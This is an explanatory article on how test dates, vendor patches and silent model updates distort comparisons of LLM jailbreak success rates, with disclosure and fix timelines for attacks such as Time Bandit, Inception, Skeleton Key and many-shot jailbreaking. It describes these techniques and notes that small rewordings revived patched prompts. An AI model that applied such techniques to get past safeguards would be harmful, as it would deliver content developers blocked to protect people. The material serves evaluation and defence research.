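# How test dates and vendor patches affect comparisons between new and older jailbreaks

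## How the test date can distort a comparison between jailbreaks

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, for example for help with fraud, weapons or harassment. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a procedure for producing inputs, meant to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A paper that proposes a new jailbreak usually reports that it succeeds more often than older ones. But developers read these papers too, and if they have blocked the older jailbreaks since publication, the new one can succeed more often without being better designed.

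### What a jailbreak paper measures

The experiment starts from a list of harmful requests. AdvBench and JailbreakBench are two lists that many papers share. The researchers pick a target model, apply the attack to each request and collect the responses. A *judge* then decides which responses count as successes. The judge can be a person, a rule (such as a search for refusal phrases) or another model. Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreed way of judging among them. They define the *attack success rate* (ASR) as

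$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D} E(x, A(M, x))}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of requests, $M$ is the target model, and $A(M, x)$ is the response the attack gets from the model for request $x$. $E$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. An ASR of 80% on 50 requests means that the judge counted 40 responses as successes.

The formula does not account for an attack's *attempt budget*, which is the number of tries, rewrites or responses it may use per request. A bigger budget can raise the ASR of almost any attack. Careful papers also test the *direct request*, which is the harmful request with no attack applied, to check that the model refuses it. They also run or cite at least one *baseline attack*, which is an older attack to compare with the new one.

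Two published ASRs are comparable only if all of these parts match, and often they don't. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns jailbreak papers into runnable code. Its slides list a reported ASR of 82.2% for QueryAttack, which recasts requests in a formal format, next to 88.0% for Past-Tense, a rewording attack. But QueryAttack was tested with AdvBench requests on GPT-4, and Past-Tense with JailbreakBench requests on GPT-4o, each under its own paper's protocol, so the six-point difference is no evidence that Past-Tense is stronger. GPT-4 was the judge for both results, but across the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, the original judges include GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama models and human annotators.

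The slides summarize attack success rate (ASR) as ASR = f(dataset, model, judge, protocol). For many models, that list should also include the test date, because a name like "GPT-4" has referred to different versions of the model over time.

### How time enters

A company that serves a model from its own machines can change the model at any time. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, usually with a dated identifier. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as of June 2023. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at successive snapshots, so the same code may reach one model in March and another in November. A *silent update* is a change to a served system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) lists reliance on "evolving proprietary APIs" among the reasons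 many jailbreak results cannot be reproduced.

Suppose a team builds an attack against this spring's model and publishes it. The developer may respond with a *targeted fix*, which blocks that attack or its close variants. Or the next version may include *general hardening*, which makes the model resist attacks broadly, including ones the developer has not seen. A year later, another team builds a new attack against the current version and tests both attacks on it. By then the developer has had a year to study the old attack but has never heard of the new one.

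*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreaking method as a process that takes in a system, a set of prompts and a judge, and returns a set of changes to apply to harmful requests. The system used in the process need not be the one under test. The two are often the same version for a new attack, but they usually differ for an old attack brought back a year later, unless somebody runs the process again. So it matters a good deal whether the old attack is replayed or re-optimised. *Replay* means sending its stored prompts unchanged to another model or at a later date. *Re-optimisation* means running its search procedure afresh against the current model. A hand-written prompt has no search procedure, so it can normally only be replayed.

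Researchers have known about these problems since at least 2023. In the introduction to *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) noted that developers had already acknowledged jailbreaks and updated their models against them. They also worried that the models might change during their tests. They collected the GPT data between 26 April and 1 May 2023, apart from one rerun after a bug fix, and the Claude data between 2 and 6 May. Within each run they shuffled the order of the queries so that an update halfway through would not affect one attack more than another.

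Their results also give an idea of how large the distortion can get. They tested AIM, a role-play prompt that ranked second by votes on a public jailbreak-sharing site that April, and combination_3, their own attack, which joins several simple techniques. On 317 harmful requests, combination_3 succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and AIM 86%. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the rates were 87% and 0%. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless control question inside one of these role-play prompts. (Their text puts every role-play attack at 0% on Claude, but their table for a smaller set of 32 requests has one at 9%.) So the new attack led by 7 points on GPT-4 and 87 on Claude, most likely because of what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. GPT-4 and Claude are different models from different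 companies, so this is not a before-and-after measurement, but a paper that had tested only on Claude would have made combination_3 look like a far bigger advance.

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) comes closer to a real before-and-after comparison. It tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023, that were all available at the same time. Each snapshot got 390 forbidden questions, and each question was tried with 24 hand-written jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from online communities. An attack counted as successful if any of the 24 worked. The prompts' ASR was 77.2% on the March snapshot, 66.1% on June's and 51.3% on November's. Takemoto's own attack, an automated rewriting method, stayed above 80% on all three. It scored 81.0% on the November snapshot, about 30 points ahead of the hand-written prompts. If it did about equally well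 on the March snapshot, it led by only about 4 points there. The two attacks and the questions were the same throughout, so most of the November lead comes from testing on a newer target. Part of the reason is that the hand-written prompts were replayed, whereas the rewriting method started afresh on each snapshot.

A jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR) can drop shortly after its prompts are published. An appendix to *JailbreakBench* describes this for GCG, an automated search for text to append to a request. GCG's ASR on GPT models fell to about 5% after the benchmark's makers released the prompts, "likely due to safety patches". This explanation is an inference from the timing.

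A later test date doesn't always make a jailbreak harder, because an old attack can work better on a newer model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran two older families of attack at full scale against three Anthropic models. The pooled ASR was 2.72% on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The ASR of a single-shot persuasion attack, which uses no search, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The effect of the test date therefore needs to be measured each time.

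An old attack's score may also drop for reasons unrelated to the target model. Ran and colleagues warn that the judge can change between two tests if it is a served model. One safeguard is to test a *frozen control*, an open-weight model whose files do not change, alongside the served target. If the old attack also scores lower on the control, something in the experiment has changed, perhaps the code or the judge. Such a control is fairly steady, since *JailbreakBench* names only one source of randomness for models that run locally, the GPU computations, and calls it usually negligible.

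### Copied and re-run baselines

Researchers comparing a new attack with an old one can take the old attack's result from its original paper (a *copied baseline*) or measure the old attack again themselves (a *re-run baseline*). The test date distorts both kinds of baseline, usually in opposite directions.

Re-running an old attack as the baseline favours the new attack if the developer has fixed the old one in the meantime. Copying the old attack's published score tends to penalise the new attack, because that score comes from a model that was easier to jailbreak. For example, TAP, an automated search that refines its prompts using the target's replies, has a reported ASR of 94% on GPT-4o, but Fang and colleagues got 0% when they ran it on the newer GPT-5.1. Their code had still reached 86% on GPT-4o, so a faulty copy of TAP is an unlikely explanation for the 0%. A new attack that scored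 60% on GPT-5.1 would trail TAP by 34 points with the copied baseline and lead it by 60 with the re-run one.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some of the attack success rates in the original publications. One reason it gives is that some of the attacks are several years old, and the models of that time may have been more susceptible to them. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluates published attacks with a stricter judge, found lower success rates on newer models, most clearly within a single model family.

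But *JailMeter* also found that some methods scored far below their originally reported results for a reason unrelated to the test date. Attacks that restate or repeatedly rewrite a request can change its meaning. The model then answers a different question from the original harmful one, and a lenient judge counts the answer as a success. So a baseline copied from an older paper may be too high because the old model was easier to jailbreak, because the old judge was too lenient, or both.

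The usual biases can also reverse. A number copied from a test on an unusually robust model makes the new attack look stronger, and a re-run on a model like Fable 5.1 may make the old one look stronger. Re-running is still the better habit because it tests both attacks on the same model and, if done carefully, with the same judge and attempt budget. But it doesn't correct for the extra time vendors have had to patch the old attack.

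### Working better now and being the better method

Papers tend to conflate the question of which attack works better today with the question of which is the better method. Re-running a baseline and reporting the test date can answer the first question while leaving the second open.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish describing a result from evaluating it, using a hypothetical test in which a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an old one 40%. Saying that the new attack succeeded more often in this test is an accurate description, but calling it "superior" is an evaluation, justified only if the two percentages measure the same kind of quantity. The researchers liken the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. No medical journal would accept that comparison, however large the sample. Much the same problem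 arises when one attack is tested a year after its publication and the other before anyone outside its team has read about it.

Some readers only need to know which jailbreaks work today. A company testing its own chatbot, for example, doesn't need to know whether an older attack failed because it was badly designed or because an efficient patch blocked it. That distinction does matter to someone trying to learn which ideas make a jailbreak strong, or whether the field is progressing.

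One fair objection to correcting for fixes is that being hard to fix is part of what makes an attack good. Takemoto argues roughly along these lines. Hand-written prompts are limited in number and a developer can blacklist them, whereas a method that produces new prompts from the current model should survive updates. The figures fit that account, but the newest of the three snapshots dates from November 2023 and the paper from January 2024, so OpenAI could not have read the paper when it made them. The result shows that the method survives updates made before its publication. The hand-written prompts faced a harder test because they had been circulating in public. Takemoto says that future updates will need continued checking.

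A test after disclosure partly closes that gap, because it gives the developer at least some chance to respond to the new attack too. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, report an average ASR of 80.7% for their new attack on three commercial models. After disclosing the attack, they added a follow-up test on a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out whether a new attack is also the better method, one would need to know how the older attacks did at the same age, on models from shortly after their own disclosure, with the same requests, judge and attempt budget.

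## Establishing when an attack was disclosed and when it was fixed

To compare two attacks at the same age, a researcher has to know when the developer could first have learned of each one and when each stopped working. Vendors rarely publish the second date, so researchers usually have to estimate it from tests, which give a range of days. Some of the five dates in a full timeline appear in the notes of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security flaws to vendors.

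| Date | Where to look | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the vendor | Disclosure statements in papers, the "notified" field in CERT/CC notes | Many papers mention a report but not its date |
| First public appearance | First version of the paper, talks, forum posts, archived pages | The best-known copy may not be the first |
| Vendor acknowledgement | Vendor posts, release notes, vendor statements in CERT/CC notes | A vendor can acknowledge an attack without fixing it |
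| Last test that succeeded | Methods sections, test logs, press reports | The test may be months older than the paper |
| First test that failed | Later papers, press reports, the researcher's own re-runs | A few refusals may be chance |

### Finding the dates

The date of the private report matters most, because the developer could have started on a fix that day, but it is often the hardest to establish. In *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) name five organisations they informed, including OpenAI. They add that only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper, but they date none of these contacts. The submission date is then the latest possible date for the report, and the only way to get a more exact one is to ask the authors.

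It is easy to date a jailbreak's first public appearance too late. Shen and colleagues found that prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked others not to share it so that it would avoid detection.

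An archived copy of a web page proves that a jailbreak prompt was public by that day, but the prompt may be older. To build a dated collection of jailbreaks, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, gathered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on jailbreak prompts, from 26 February to 27 December 2023. They start each prompt's history on the day its net votes peaked. This suits their goal of simulating what users would be sending, but it makes their timestamps a poor source of disclosure dates.

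A paper's publication date is a bad substitute for the date of an attack's last success or first failure. A test must fall between the release of the model and the first version of the paper, which can be many months apart. The cautious rule is to use the earliest possible date for the last success and the latest possible date for the first failure. This is unnecessary when researchers report the days on which they collected their data, as Wei and colleagues did.

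### Why a fix date is usually an interval

Suppose a researcher discloses an attack on 1 November 2023. It still works on 2 February 2024 and fails on 16 February. The fix arrived at some point in those two weeks, so the lag is between 93 and 107 days. Writing "fixed on 16 February" would claim more than the tests show, and so would quoting the midpoint of 100 days without the range. If $D$ is the disclosure date, $S$ the last success and $F$ the first failure, the lag $L$ satisfies

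$$S - D \le L \le F - D$$

When the disclosure date is uncertain too, and lies somewhere between $D_1$ and $D_2$, the range widens to

$$S - D_2 \le L \le F - D_1$$

The lag between disclosure and fix is worth calculating twice, once from the private report and once from the first public appearance. If the vendor had advance notice, the second lag can be zero or negative.

If the attack still works at the last test, only a minimum lag is known. If testing in the example had stopped on 2 February, the lag would be "at least 93 days". Such cases belong in any average of lags, calculated with a method that can handle minimum values, because leaving them out removes the slowest fixes and makes vendors look faster than they are. If the attack fails at the first test after disclosure, the result gives a maximum lag at best, and the attack may never have worked on that model.

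"Fails" also needs a definition, since most attacks work only some of the time. An attack that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), but 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. Testers should therefore set the number of attempts, and the ASR below which the attack counts as fixed, before they start. SecurityWeek could not reproduce some newly disclosed jailbreaks of ChatGPT-4o and took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched them. That may well be right, but a failed reproduction can show only that the fix was in place by the time of the test, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many times the reporters tried.

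A successful test and a later failed one can bracket the date of a fix only if both use the same system and the same kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. If one paper had succeeded with fraud requests in March and another had failed with biological ones in May, the two results would not show that the attack was fixed between those months.

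### Four documented cases

CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covers "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that exploits a model's confusion about historical periods. SC Media reported that its finder, Dave Kuszmar, discovered it in November 2024 and went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published the note on 30 January 2025. According to the note, OpenAI had "mitigated" the problem by then, but the note gives no date for this. If "mitigated" means blocked, OpenAI fixed the problem within 45 days of CERT/CC's notification. CERT/CC's testers had also reproduced the jailbreak, on an unstated date. ChatGPT removed their prompt as a policy violation but then answered it anyway, so a tester who recorded only the removal notice would have wrongly logged the attack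 as a failure.

The second case involves several vendors. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak based on nested fiction, called "Inception", and another that asks the model how not to reply to a request. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the report on 25 April. By then OpenAI had had 50 days' notice and X had had 17, so a researcher who tested ChatGPT and Grok that day would have been comparing vendors that had had very different amounts of time to respond.

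The vendors' responses in this case are hard to establish. CERT/CC writes that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services, but the only statement in its vendor table is DeepSeek's, dated 27 March. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. It thus acknowledged the problem after 21 days but did not report a fix. The table marks DeepSeek "Not Affected", although the description lists it among the affected services for both jailbreaks. Microsoft's Copilot is also on that list, but the table has no notification date for Microsoft.

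A vendor's own announcement can be just as incomplete. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a multi-turn attack that persuades a model to loosen its guidelines. The post's web address dates it to 26 June 2024. But Mark Russinovich of Microsoft had already covered the attack briefly in a conference talk under the name "Master Key", so a search for "Skeleton Key" would miss its first public appearance. In Microsoft's tests from April to May 2024, the attack succeeded on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Microsoft told the affected vendors before publishing but does not say when. By the time of the post, it had added protections to its own products, but it did not report what the other vendors had done.

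*Rapid Response*, a later paper by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), extends that timeline a little. They tested defences against six attacks, including Skeleton Key, for which they cite Microsoft's June post. For each model, they left out attacks that never succeeded. They kept Skeleton Key for GPT-4o, so it still worked at least occasionally on that model, probably after the post appeared. Any fix therefore probably came after disclosure, but the results don't set an upper limit on the delay.

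In the fourth case, developers had advance notice of the attack, which fills a long prompt with example dialogues. Before Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) appeared on 2 April 2024, the company had briefed other AI developers and put some mitigations in place on its own systems. Anyone who tried the attack on Claude that day was therefore testing a system with partial defences. Many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o was the only combination that Peng and colleagues left out because it never succeeded. Without an earlier success on GPT-4o, this failure can't show whether or when the attack was fixed. The briefing may have helped, since OpenAI released GPT-4o a month after Anthropic's post, but the version of the attack that Peng and colleagues used may also not have suited that model.

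Advance notice is common enough that researchers should check for it every time. Microsoft also shared its findings on Crescendo, another multi-turn attack, with other vendors soon after discovering it. Davies said his team had found, reported and helped fix attacks while working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, but he gave no dates. In these cases, researchers should count an attack's age from the private report.

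Even a public attack may stay unfixed, though. Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public.

### How long jailbreak prompts survive

Shen and colleagues have the most evidence on how long jailbreak prompts last. They collected 1,405 prompts from 14 sources, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. Five of these prompts had an attack success rate of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had "persisted online for over 240 days".

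The 240-day figure measures how long people kept sharing the prompt, not how long OpenAI took to fix it. The 95% success rates come from model snapshots dated March 2023, which stayed available under their own names, so the rates can't show whether the prompt still worked on the version of ChatGPT in use on day 240.

A separate experiment in the same paper says more about fixes. Shen and colleagues ran the prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5:

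| Snapshot (2023) | Direct requests | Prompts from the 11 largest families | Sample of other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Direct requests succeeded equally often throughout, so the November snapshot had not become stricter about the questions themselves. The rate is high because the questions include milder topics such as legal and financial advice. The change that blocked the prompts entered the GPT-3.5 snapshots between 13 June and 6 November, a window of 146 days. The oldest large family of prompts first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. If that family followed the average, it was blocked between 156 and 302 days later. This range applies only to the snapshots, since OpenAI could have protected the ChatGPT website earlier by other means.

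The fix seems to have been narrow. The November snapshot refused to answer even a simple sum when the question came with a jailbreak prompt that no longer worked, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. Small changes to the prompt text raised the best attack success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. A fix date may therefore apply only to one exact wording, so the timeline should record which wording the researcher tested.

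Takemoto found a much gentler decline across the same three snapshots, but the two results are compatible. Takemoto's measure required only one prompt in the set to work, so a few prompts that still worked were enough to keep the rate up. Shen and colleagues also found three prompts outside the large families that still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November.

### What vendors change, and how quickly

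A vendor can block a jailbreak in several places. An *input filter* checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an *output filter* checks the response before the user sees it. The vendor can also edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, or retrain the model itself. Microsoft's advice on Skeleton Key covers both filters, the system prompt, and monitoring for repeated abuse.

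In principle, editing the system prompt is the fastest fix, because it only changes text. Retraining is the slowest. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a frontier model is expensive and time-consuming, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A filter can be a much smaller model, which the vendor can update separately from the main model.

One experiment gives an idea of how often a filter needs updating. Researchers trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months as the jailbreaks changed. They also retrained it every week on its own labels, without new human labelling. When both versions were set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained one caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period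 and the unchanged one caught 95.8%.

These figures show how a filter performs as it ages, but they don't directly measure how long vendors take to fix an attack. Much of the collection is simulated, with prompts drawn according to their votes on JailbreakChat. Weekly retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The retrained detector caught only 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks missing from the collection. So a vendor that updates quickly may still be slow to block a new kind of attack, at least until someone supplies examples of it.

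Peng and colleagues found that a defence may need very few examples of an attack. They gave each defence a single successful example of each attack type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per type, and the researchers used these to fine-tune an input filter. The ASR fell by an average of 99.6% on further attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on variants that the filter had not seen. The filter's average ASR over both sets was about 12% without the generated prompts and 1.3% with them.

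If a filter can learn an attack from one example, most of a real vendor's lag probably comes from noticing the attack and then building, testing and deploying the change. Peng and colleagues stress both stages, but they measured how many examples a filter needs, not how many days a fix takes. They also assumed that a vendor can recognise successful jailbreaks after the fact.

A fix that is quick to deploy can also be more effective than a slower one. Anthropic tried fine-tuning a model to refuse many-shot attacks, but this only increased the number of example dialogues needed to get harmful answers. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

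Some kinds of fix are also easier for outsiders to date than others. A retrained model usually arrives as a new snapshot with a release date, but a filter or system prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. It may also cover only one way of reaching the model. For example, Microsoft's input filter is on by default, with an adjustable threshold, for models it hosts in its Azure catalogue. An attack can therefore be blocked on one service and still work on the same model elsewhere, and a timeline that names only the model would not distinguish the two cases.

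### The missing data, and proposals to collect it

No public dataset seems to pair disclosure dates with fix dates for a large number of jailbreaks. None of the four cases above has a published fix date, and the bracket from Shen and colleagues is nearly five months wide. The documented cases are also not typical, because in each one somebody contacted the vendors and wrote about it. A prompt that spreads on Discord may go unfixed for much longer, or a vendor that watches the forums may block it within days. This evidence is too weak to justify correcting a comparison with a "typical" lag, so it is safer to bracket each baseline attack separately.

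Better reporting would help with part of this. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes standard flaw reports, bounty programmes and a centre to coordinate disclosure between developers. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), each report would identify the system, carry timestamps and explain how to reproduce the flaw, ideally with a measure of how often the bad output occurs. The centre would pass the report to every affected developer and, after a delay, to the public. For a jailbreak that works on many models, this would record when each vendor was notified, as CERT/CC's notes already do.

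The private disclosure date is especially important because public disclosure can come much later. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, requires finders to keep a submission confidential for a two-week validation period and, if the programme contracts for it, until the coordinated disclosure date.

Current reporting forms often fail to record which system an attack worked on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to free-text fields. Developers told them that they also need the version, the means of access and the user's location. A researcher dating an attack's last success needs at least the version and means of access, because a report that it worked on "Claude" in March could refer to several versions and several products. Longpre and colleagues built a shared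 form that sends one standard report to several recipients. One recipient, CERT/CC, will review the reports and arrange disclosure with affected vendors where warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That would help to date the disclosure, but someone would still have to run the attack again to date the fix.

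## Checking whether the model under test has changed

Re-running an old attack can show when a fix was made only if the researcher knows which system the attack reached, and the model's name alone may not identify it. Choosing a fixed model identifier removes part of the uncertainty. To detect any remaining changes, the researcher needs a set of test prompts and a way to tell a real change from ordinary randomness in the outputs.

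### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a served model into three layers. The model layer is the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the numerical precision at which the provider stores them. The system layer includes the system prompt, the safety filters, the tools available to the model and the *routing*, which determines which copy or version of a model handles a request. The surface layer is the means of access, such as a chatbot, the developer's own API (the interface through which programs send requests) or a cloud host.

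Two hosts can serve the same open-weight model at different precisions. Together AI serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

The software around the weights can change too. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster on 3 February 2026 by improving this software, without changing the weights. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Tests of image-based jailbreaks need to take account of the date of this fix, though text-only tests probably don't.

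System prompts and routing can change just as quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT on 22 January 2026, meant to make its default personality more conversational. Routing can also change by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on routing errors in August 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, even though customers were still using the same API in the same way.

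Cloud hosts add their own differences. Azure, for example, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. The later date helps researchers who need to test an older model, as long as they don't treat the two services as interchangeable.

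A model can behave very differently in a chatbot and through an API, even when the provider presents the two as the same model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of four set-ups: ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the chatbot and the API. Another model played a user prone to delusions, and human graders scored how far each reply encouraged or resisted the delusions. GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chatbot. For GPT-5 the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction, with 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the chatbot. These scores don't measure jailbreaks, but they are a good reason not to compare an old attack's result on the ChatGPT website with a new attack's result through the API.

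### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall also surveyed what outsiders can find out about such changes. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety reports, plus four that apply only to hosts. One person scored all the providers using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently. The results describe what companies publish, and a company may keep much better records internally.

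| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that the served system is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |
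| The dated snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

To *pin* a model is to request a fixed snapshot by its identifier instead of using an alias. The table suggests that pinning is often possible, but that finding out which snapshot an alias pointed to on a past date usually isn't. The changelog count matters most for dating fixes, because a patch against a known jailbreak is a safety-relevant change, and seven of the nine providers do not flag such changes in their changelogs.

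Even a provider that publishes a lot may not say which served model it tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match these names to the identifiers customers request, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, so it gets partial credit in the table. But a model name in an API response is only the provider's own statement about what it served.

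Replicate, a model hosting service, comes closer to proving that a model has not changed. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployment itself, and keeps old versions available. A researcher who records the hash can later confirm that the same files are running. Developers of closed models could offer something similar, though a hash of the weights alone would not cover a filter or system prompt.

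The alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and DeepSeek's release notes record ten releases behind it over nineteen months. Although these updates were public, readers of a paper that reports only "deepseek-chat" and a year of publication can't tell which of several models was tested.

OpenAI's chat-latest changes even more often. The changelog has five entries between 5 May and 7 October 2026 that announce a release or update of it, and none gives a dated identifier for the underlying model. If the paper gives the test date, the researcher can at least look up which two entries the test fell between.

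### Is a pinned identifier enough?

Pinning a model version protects against changes that occur when a vendor points an alias to a newer version. It is harder to establish whether pinning also guarantees stable behaviour, but the most dramatic published evidence that it doesn't is weaker than it first appears.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used the pinned snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. An agent tried 11 styles of answering, GPT-4o compared its answers with answers in a fixed style, and the agent moved towards the styles that won. Liu measured how much the agent's preferences on visual tasks depended on whether it had trained on text tasks first. This effect averaged 1.176 over eight repetitions in May 2026, but in June, with the same protocol and model identifier, it was exactly zero in all eight. Liu concludes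 that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

Eight repetitions are enough to rule out chance when the gap is this wide, but they don't identify the cause. Liu reached GPT-4o through api2d, a proxy that forwards customers' requests. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment on the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, at 1.254 over five repetitions. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks. It seems at least as likely that the proxy had a fault or substituted another model. Liu treats the DMXAPI tests as a replication on the official API but also lists the lack of such a replication as a limitation. An exact zero could also come from a fault in the experiment, and Liu excluded another all-zero GPT-4o result as a data artefact.

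Intermediaries sometimes serve something other than the official model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared outputs from three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer commercial models, with outputs from the official versions. At one service, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed statistically from the official models on two benchmarks. The study labels the services by letter, so this isn't evidence against api2d in particular. The finding is still a good reason to test jailbreaks through the developer's own API, or to name the intermediary if that isn't possible.

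A longer record comes from materials science, where Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti gave GPT models the same prediction task repeatedly over 18 months for *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026). GPT-4's error deviated from its average by at most 9%, GPT-3.5's by up to 19% and GPT-4o's by up to 43%. The researchers attribute the GPT-4o figure to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. But they give no dated identifier for GPT-4o, so the jump may only reflect the alias moving to a new snapshot, which would be a reason to pin the model version when testing.

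Kirgis and colleagues report a similar jump, and theirs definitely involves an alias. They compared tests of gpt-5-chat-latest from mid-August and early October 2025, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same grader model. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August figures came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, whose code they largely reused. GPT-4o's scores stayed roughly the same between the two dates, which makes a difference in set-up a less likely explanation, because a change in the grader or the simulated user should have moved those scores too.

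OpenAI may also have disclosed the change. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to handle mental-health conversations better. It also described a chart in which the August version became less safe as chats grew longer and the October version did not. The site is a weak source, but the dates and the subject fit. If the update had reached the alias by the October test, the model's name did not reflect a disclosed change.

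So only Liu's case involves a pinned identifier, and it has a good alternative explanation. But pinning isn't sufficient, because a provider can change the serving software without changing the weights, as OpenAI did when it sped up GPT-5.2, and can change filters in the same way. It is therefore sensible to pin the snapshot where possible and still test it for changes.

### Testing for change step by step

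The test needs four things: a fixed set of prompts, repeated samples, a comparison within one day and then a comparison across dates.

A *probe* is a prompt that the researcher sends repeatedly to detect changes in the model. A useful set contains harmless questions, direct harmful requests and some borderline requests that the model refuses only part of the time. The borderline requests are the most sensitive to change. If a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, its safety training could become considerably weaker before a few dozen responses showed any difference. The researcher must keep the wording and the settings fixed, including the system prompt, the maximum response length and the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is.

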